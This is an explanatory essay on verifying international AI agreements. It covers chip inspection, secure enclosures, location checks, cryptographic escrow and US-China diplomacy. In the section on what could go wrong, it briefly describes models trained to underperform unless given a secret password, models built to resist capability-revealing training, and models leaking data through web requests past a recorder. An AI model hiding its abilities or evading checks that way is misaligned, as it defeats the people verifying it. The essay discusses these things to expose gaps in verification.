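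Even if the new chips arrived quickly, a rival could not inspect one without destroying it. An examiner would have to image each layer with a scanning microscope and then strip it away to reach the next, through dozens of layers and tens of billions of transistors. The results would prove little about any other chip, because nobody knows how to show that two finished chips are identical.

The rivals could watch each other's chips being designed and made, but that would expose the makers' trade secrets. A 2026 survey from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, cited by Cankaya and colleagues, found that no single technique for verifying chip design or manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Examiners can check older, slower chips, and these chips may be enough for off-chip hardware.

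The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a compromise between the two approaches. It places a secure processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor checks the data going in and out of the chip and can enforce rules, so the two sides have to trust the processor and its enclosure but not the AI chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that some versions could work with existing chips, while the strongest would need redesigned hardware around the chip. Building a suitable enclosure is still an unsolved engineering problem, partly because AI chips need so much cooling.

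Some proposals would also have chips prove where they are. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes t seconds puts the chip within a distance of

d = (speed of light × t) / 2.

If a server receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Using several servers can narrow the area, although internet delays make the estimate rough. The method fails if someone copies the chip's private key, because another machine can then reply in its place.

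*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, assesses location checks as a way to catch chips smuggled past American export controls. It recommends a central system of these signals, backed by physical inspections to follow up leads, as the most robust and feasible option. CSET expects the cost to be manageable but significant, and warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. Under a treaty, location checks could show that a declared chip had moved, but not what it was computing.

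### Military chips in shipping containers

If an army refuses to reveal where its AI chips are, Harack and colleagues suggest using data centers built into standard shipping containers. Both sides would inspect a container and its contents at a shared facility and then seal it. The army could then move it anywhere, and sensors and cryptographic signals would show the Verifier that nobody had opened it. The army would route these signals through its own network to hide their origin. If contact stopped for longer than an agreed time, the army would have to bring the container back for inspection.

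Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative. The sensor data might reveal the location, so the parties would have to blur it or analyze it only in secret. Every broken chip would go unrepaired or require a trip back to the facility. Armies might also refuse to let anyone check their computations in detail, even in a neutral data center, in which case an agreement might cover only summary information.

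### What could still go wrong

All of these systems would face attack by states. In 2025, Harack and colleagues wrote that experts did not believe any civilian AI data center could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities, and that achieving that level of security would take years. Verification makes defense harder because information must regularly leave the building. The neutral data center would be an especially attractive target because it would hold secrets from both sides. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that states could probably get around the hardware checks until research progresses substantially.

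The tests can also miss dangerous models. A model might learn something dangerous from permitted documents alone, so it could comply with a rule about training data and still be a threat. The Verifier could also test the finished model's abilities, but a developer can train a model to perform badly unless it receives a secret password. Testers sometimes uncover hidden abilities by training the model a little further, but that would not work on a model built to resist further training.

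Harack and colleagues also acknowledge that the scheme alone cannot verify computations that use outside tools such as the internet. A recorder could prove that a model received a certain web page, but not what another computer did to produce it. The model could also send data out through its requests. Harack and colleagues describe both as potentially unresolvable. These problems matter more now that leading models work as agents, which routinely search the web, run programs and use other online services. The scheme also could not verify a training run in which a model learned by using the live internet, unless the developer replaced the internet with a closed copy inside the perimeter.

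## Would rival states accept each stage, and would it arrive in time?

Inspections could begin well before the hardware is ready, so a cautious government might want to see them work before paying for anything more. Waiting would delay the later stages. Harack and colleagues estimate that their schemes for regulating AI would need a year or more of serious groundwork, possibly several years, before states could fully verify compliance.

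The Oxford researchers expect the hardware to take one to three years to reach wide coverage. If the parties spend the first year of a treaty on inspections alone and then start on the hardware, it would be ready two to four years after signature. If they start both at signature, it would be ready after one to three years. If engineers start two years before signature, it would be ready no later than a year after signature. The risk of starting early is that the treaty is never signed and the equipment goes unused.

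Mauricio Baker, who later led the RAND study, argued for early preparation in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). He wanted researchers to develop affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and governments to build a deliberately incomplete verification system with enough legal authority and precedent that they could fill the gaps quickly once they had the political will. He concluded that, with this preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear arms control had managed.

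Scher and Thiergart list other work that must start early, including mutually trusted data centers, better protection for model weights, and chips that can run models but not train them. Some of this work needs no treaty. For example, a government can record where its own AI chips are, and Harack and colleagues think these records would be worth having even if the government never shared them.

### Do the four assumptions still hold?

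The Oxford study's first pessimistic assumption is that developers can train a large model across many data centers with little loss of efficiency. The evidence for this is from 2024. By then, Google had trained Gemini 1.5 in more than one data center, and other researchers had published promising results. None of this shows that a state could secretly train a leading model across dozens of small sites.

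However, current practice is a poor guide to what a violator would do. Scher and Thiergart expect the largest training runs to stay in a few big data centers as long as those runs are legal. A ban would give a violator a reason to split a run among sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each.

The second assumption, rapid progress in algorithms, makes small sites matter more each year. If a capability needs an amount of compute C today, and that requirement halves every h years, then after t years it needs

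C / 2^(t/h).

If the number of chips needed for a given capability halves every year (h = 1 year), a capability that takes 40,000 chips today would take 5,000 in three years, which is about how long the full verification system might take to build. A treaty that covered only the largest sites at signature could be out of date before the verification hardware was finished. Harack and colleagues cite ample evidence of fast progress, again mostly from 2024, but do not commit to a rate, so these numbers are only an illustration.

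Since then, some of the concern has moved from training models to using them. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The think tank IFP says the statement is about automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers. A developer can do much of that work by running models it already has.

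Harack and colleagues think rules about running models are harder to verify than rules about making them. Records of running models contain more private information, and even a small amount of use might be enough to design a weapon. Most existing methods of checking a model's output also take many times longer than producing it. None of the four assumptions covers this difficulty, so the scheme may be less cautious than it looks.

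The third assumption is that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work. This now appears to be American policy. In June 2026, the White House issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to adopt AI rapidly for intelligence and warfighting, according to *AI* (2026), a bulletin on Washington from the law firm Mintz.

There is less evidence for the fourth point, that treaties may have to cover military AI work in detail. Recent proposals mostly concern the companies that develop leading models, so a first agreement might leave out the armed forces. Their chips would then be missing from the count.

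### Why a state might refuse the first step

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, but the United States wanted seven. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests.

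*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) treats the two numbers as political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept. Neither number of inspections would have brought certainty. If 20 suspicious tremors had occurred in a year and one had been a bomb, inspectors choosing sites at random would have had a 15 percent chance of finding it with three visits and a 35 percent chance with seven.

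Daley draws three warnings from arms control and argues that the problems they describe make each other worse in AI verification. More monitoring exposes more secrets, but restricting what the monitors see leaves more doubt about compliance. Better AI analysis helps a Verifier find violations, but also helps it infer things the treaty was never supposed to reveal. Politicians who oppose the deal can then point to the remaining doubt and demand more monitoring.

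The Oxford scheme is meant to break this cycle with computers that release only the result of a check. But inspections would begin years before those computers are ready, when states have the least protection for their secrets. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access can often replace technology that isn't ready, and they assume strong political support for a deal from the start. If they are right, states could have a treaty sooner by giving each other more access, but that is hard to ask of governments that want verification because they don't trust each other.

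States have reasons for reluctance besides the risk of cheating. Daley considers a fairly modest bargain in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. Neither would have to stop training, but each would have some warning of what the other was building. He thinks the bargain is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last. A state that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to give its rival that warning.

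Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China, which is behind, will not agree to slow down on terms that keep it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both sides.

Verification can address a country's worry that its rival would keep developing AI during a pause, but it cannot settle who should be ahead. US Vice President JD Vance raised this worry when an interviewer asked whether the United States might pause. He said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls this the assurance dilemma and says it could become the main obstacle to a deal if AI's risks become more obvious.

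### Ways to make the first step smaller

Cryptographic escrow is one of several techniques Harack and colleagues describe for phasing in an agreement. Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed it for treaty declarations in 2019. A state lists the location and contents of its sensitive sites and gives the Verifier a cryptographic commitment to each entry. The state opens entries later, on a schedule or in response to a challenge from the Verifier.

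Some escrow entries should be opened at random, because a state could put false entries in an escrow that nobody opens. If a state commits to a list of 200 sites and falsifies 10 of them, a Verifier that picks 20 entries at random and can check each one fully has about a 66 percent chance of picking at least one false entry. Random openings cannot reveal a site that the state left off the list. If the Verifier finds such a site by other means, it can demand the matching entry, and the state will have none to open.

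Delay reassures the Prover, but it also gives a cheat more time. With the example payoffs in the repeated game described earlier, cooperation held when detection took three rounds but not when it took four. If ordinary checks take two rounds to expose a violation, an escrow that adds two more would make cheating worthwhile. Harack and colleagues suggest starting with a long delay and gradually shortening it. In its early years, such a treaty would suit rules whose violation does limited damage during the delay.

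States could also exempt a few sites or computing jobs at first. The treaty would have to cap these exemptions, and even their number could reveal, for example, how much of a country's compute its military uses. A third party might carry out the first inspections and pass its reports to the Verifier after a delay. The parties could take over the inspections once they were used to them.

Another option is to start with the newest AI chips, which are the most capable and in many cases already have confidential computing. But the older chips would still pose a risk. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and the treaty covers every new chip. After three years, the uncovered chips make up only an eighth of the stock. If the compute needed for a given capability has halved each year, though, those chips can produce that capability eight times as often as before, provided they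 still work. A treaty that starts with new chips therefore needs to set a date for covering the older ones.

Harack and colleagues suggest that armies could run finished AI models in sealed containers at secret locations, while all major development took place in large data centers at known sites. This would keep the systems in use hidden but leave the development centers exposed to attack if a state left the treaty, which might discourage it from leaving. The arrangement depends on both sides believing that new models could shift the balance of power but wider use of existing ones could not. The growth of automated research makes that harder to believe.

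Keeping AI data centers away from weapons sites would make all of this easier, but only if governments plan for it before they build. The location of the neutral data center matters too, because a host state that left the treaty might seize whatever was on its territory. A third country might be more acceptable. In September 2026, the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposed Australia as a contributor to verification because it has no leading AI developers to protect. The article acknowledges that Beijing and Washington are unlikely to trust Australia equally, since it is an American ally.

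### How other plans combine the tools

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) groups the tools by what they require from the inspected state. Satellites and other national technical means need little or no access, inspections need the state's permission, and a third group needs rules about the hardware. These groups are in roughly the same order as the Oxford estimates, although the paper sorts by access, not readiness.

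*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the study Baker led, presents the tools as layers that states would build in parallel. It divides the Verifier's work into four tasks: confirming that models and their outputs were produced as declared, testing whether they have the required properties, accounting for the use of known data centers, and ruling out hidden ones.

Three of the six layers use hardware: security features in AI chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence work. Baker and colleagues believe each layer could verify compliance on its own if states built it fully, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. Satellite images and public information would only supplement these layers.

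Half of the verification layers that Baker and colleagues describe rely on people, but Harack and colleagues would not make a high-stakes treaty depend on staff whom a government can choose and threaten. They disagree partly because Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, which usually involve many potential witnesses. Harack and colleagues also try to cover small sites and secret military work, where there may be few witnesses.

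The plans differ less about hardware, as this comparison shows.

| Tool | Harack and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Quick to create, but too weak alone when stakes are high | Most readily available, with unclear effectiveness | Under a year to set up, and likely to be effective |
| Security features in existing chips | Could allow a fast rollout, but need testing against states | Unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges | Basic versions soon, but perhaps not secure against states |
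| Hardware outside the AI chip | Possibly several months | Needs research, though some versions could fit existing chips | Under two years to design and test one version |
| Mutually trusted data center | Essential, but not yet clearly possible | Small trusted clusters needed for some checks | Difficult, so work must start early |

Scher and Thiergart think that physical inspections could start immediately if states allowed them, but that most of the mechanisms they reviewed need years of research first. The Oxford estimate of several months for off-chip equipment is the most optimistic of the three, and it is more convincing for building a narrow device than for securing a whole system against attack.

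Baker and colleagues say engineers need a way to compare a scanned chip with its published design, and software that can show from network traffic that a group of chips ran only the declared job. Engineers also need tests that detect data designed by a cheat to pass a partial rerun, and server enclosures that reveal tampering. Baker and colleagues want funding for this work, pilot programs, and teams of skilled attackers who try to break the results. The network recorder that Cankaya and colleagues designed in 2026 addresses two of the four verification tasks, confirming how declared results were produced and accounting for known data centers. It does not address the other two, testing models and finding hidden sites.

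A simpler tool could come between inspections and network recorders. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting how fast data can move in and out of a group of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast connections to each other but a very slow one to everything else. They could still answer users' questions in text, but they could not efficiently join a large training run, which requires chips to exchange far more data. Inspectors would have to check and monitor the connections, but nobody would have to reveal any code. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough. The limit would help verify a cap on the size of training runs, though not a ban on particular training data.

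### Where governments stand

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks, but their public positions are still far from an inspection treaty. The May 2026 summit in Beijing produced a new dialogue on AI. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced it as a formal outcome, while Washington had issued no matching statement at the time of writing. By September, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' next meeting. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) also lists AI among the subjects of Xi Jinping's White House visit that month.

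IFP recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures jointly, and asks national AI institutes in other countries to build the technical capacity for them. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 has already created a voluntary framework for the government to review advanced models before release, as Mintz describes. American officials may learn how to test a model from these reviews, but China has no way to confirm the results.

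In November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office proposed a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI, which would cover independent checks among other topics. This could make verification a subject of diplomacy, but states would still have to agree on who may enter a data center, which is much harder than agreeing that checks should exist.

Scher and Thiergart argue that American controls on chip exports concentrate AI chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments would need to join a treaty. Strong controls might make a treaty unnecessary for a while, if the United States kept its lead and protected its models from theft. But Salib expects China to reject that outcome, and Beijing would see a treaty that froze the current distribution of chips as a continuation of the same policy.

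Verification could also give both sides something to trade. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States might replace some blanket bans with narrower rules if it could check how buyers abroad used its chips. Chip makers would then sell more, and buyers would have a reason to accept monitoring. China would still have to trust American hardware or have its own chips included on equal terms.

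Researchers from the United States and China have started to work on verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how to turn the aims of an agreement into specific claims that someone can check. It considers three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and notes that the mechanisms vary in maturity. It also calls for more research, testing, and contact with officials and companies. The paper is evidence that experts on both sides can agree on the problem, but it does not commit either government.

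Practical tests are still small. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo describes a pilot it is building, which records the network traffic of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats some of the calculations. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a testbed in a government-funded research institute, on machines that do real work. The institute plans the attacks without showing Lucid the plan in advance. Both companies develop the technology they recommend, so Lucid's use of outside attackers is especially useful.

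Public money supports some of this work, and the UK AI Security Institute took part in the confidential-computing demonstration mentioned earlier. Rival governments appear to have no official joint pilot, although they could be running one in secret. Australia has relevant institutions but no program for verifying AI agreements. One office verifies nuclear and chemical commitments and the AI Safety Institute tests models, but according to a Lowy Institute article, the AI institute has no explicit mandate for verification. The article proposes that the two offices plan a joint research program and that data center operators volunteer their sites for trials.

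Amodo points to the Joint Verification Experiment as a model for cooperation. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods, before either country had ratified the treaty that needed those measurements. An AI version could begin with a rack of civilian chips and a training run that contained no secrets.
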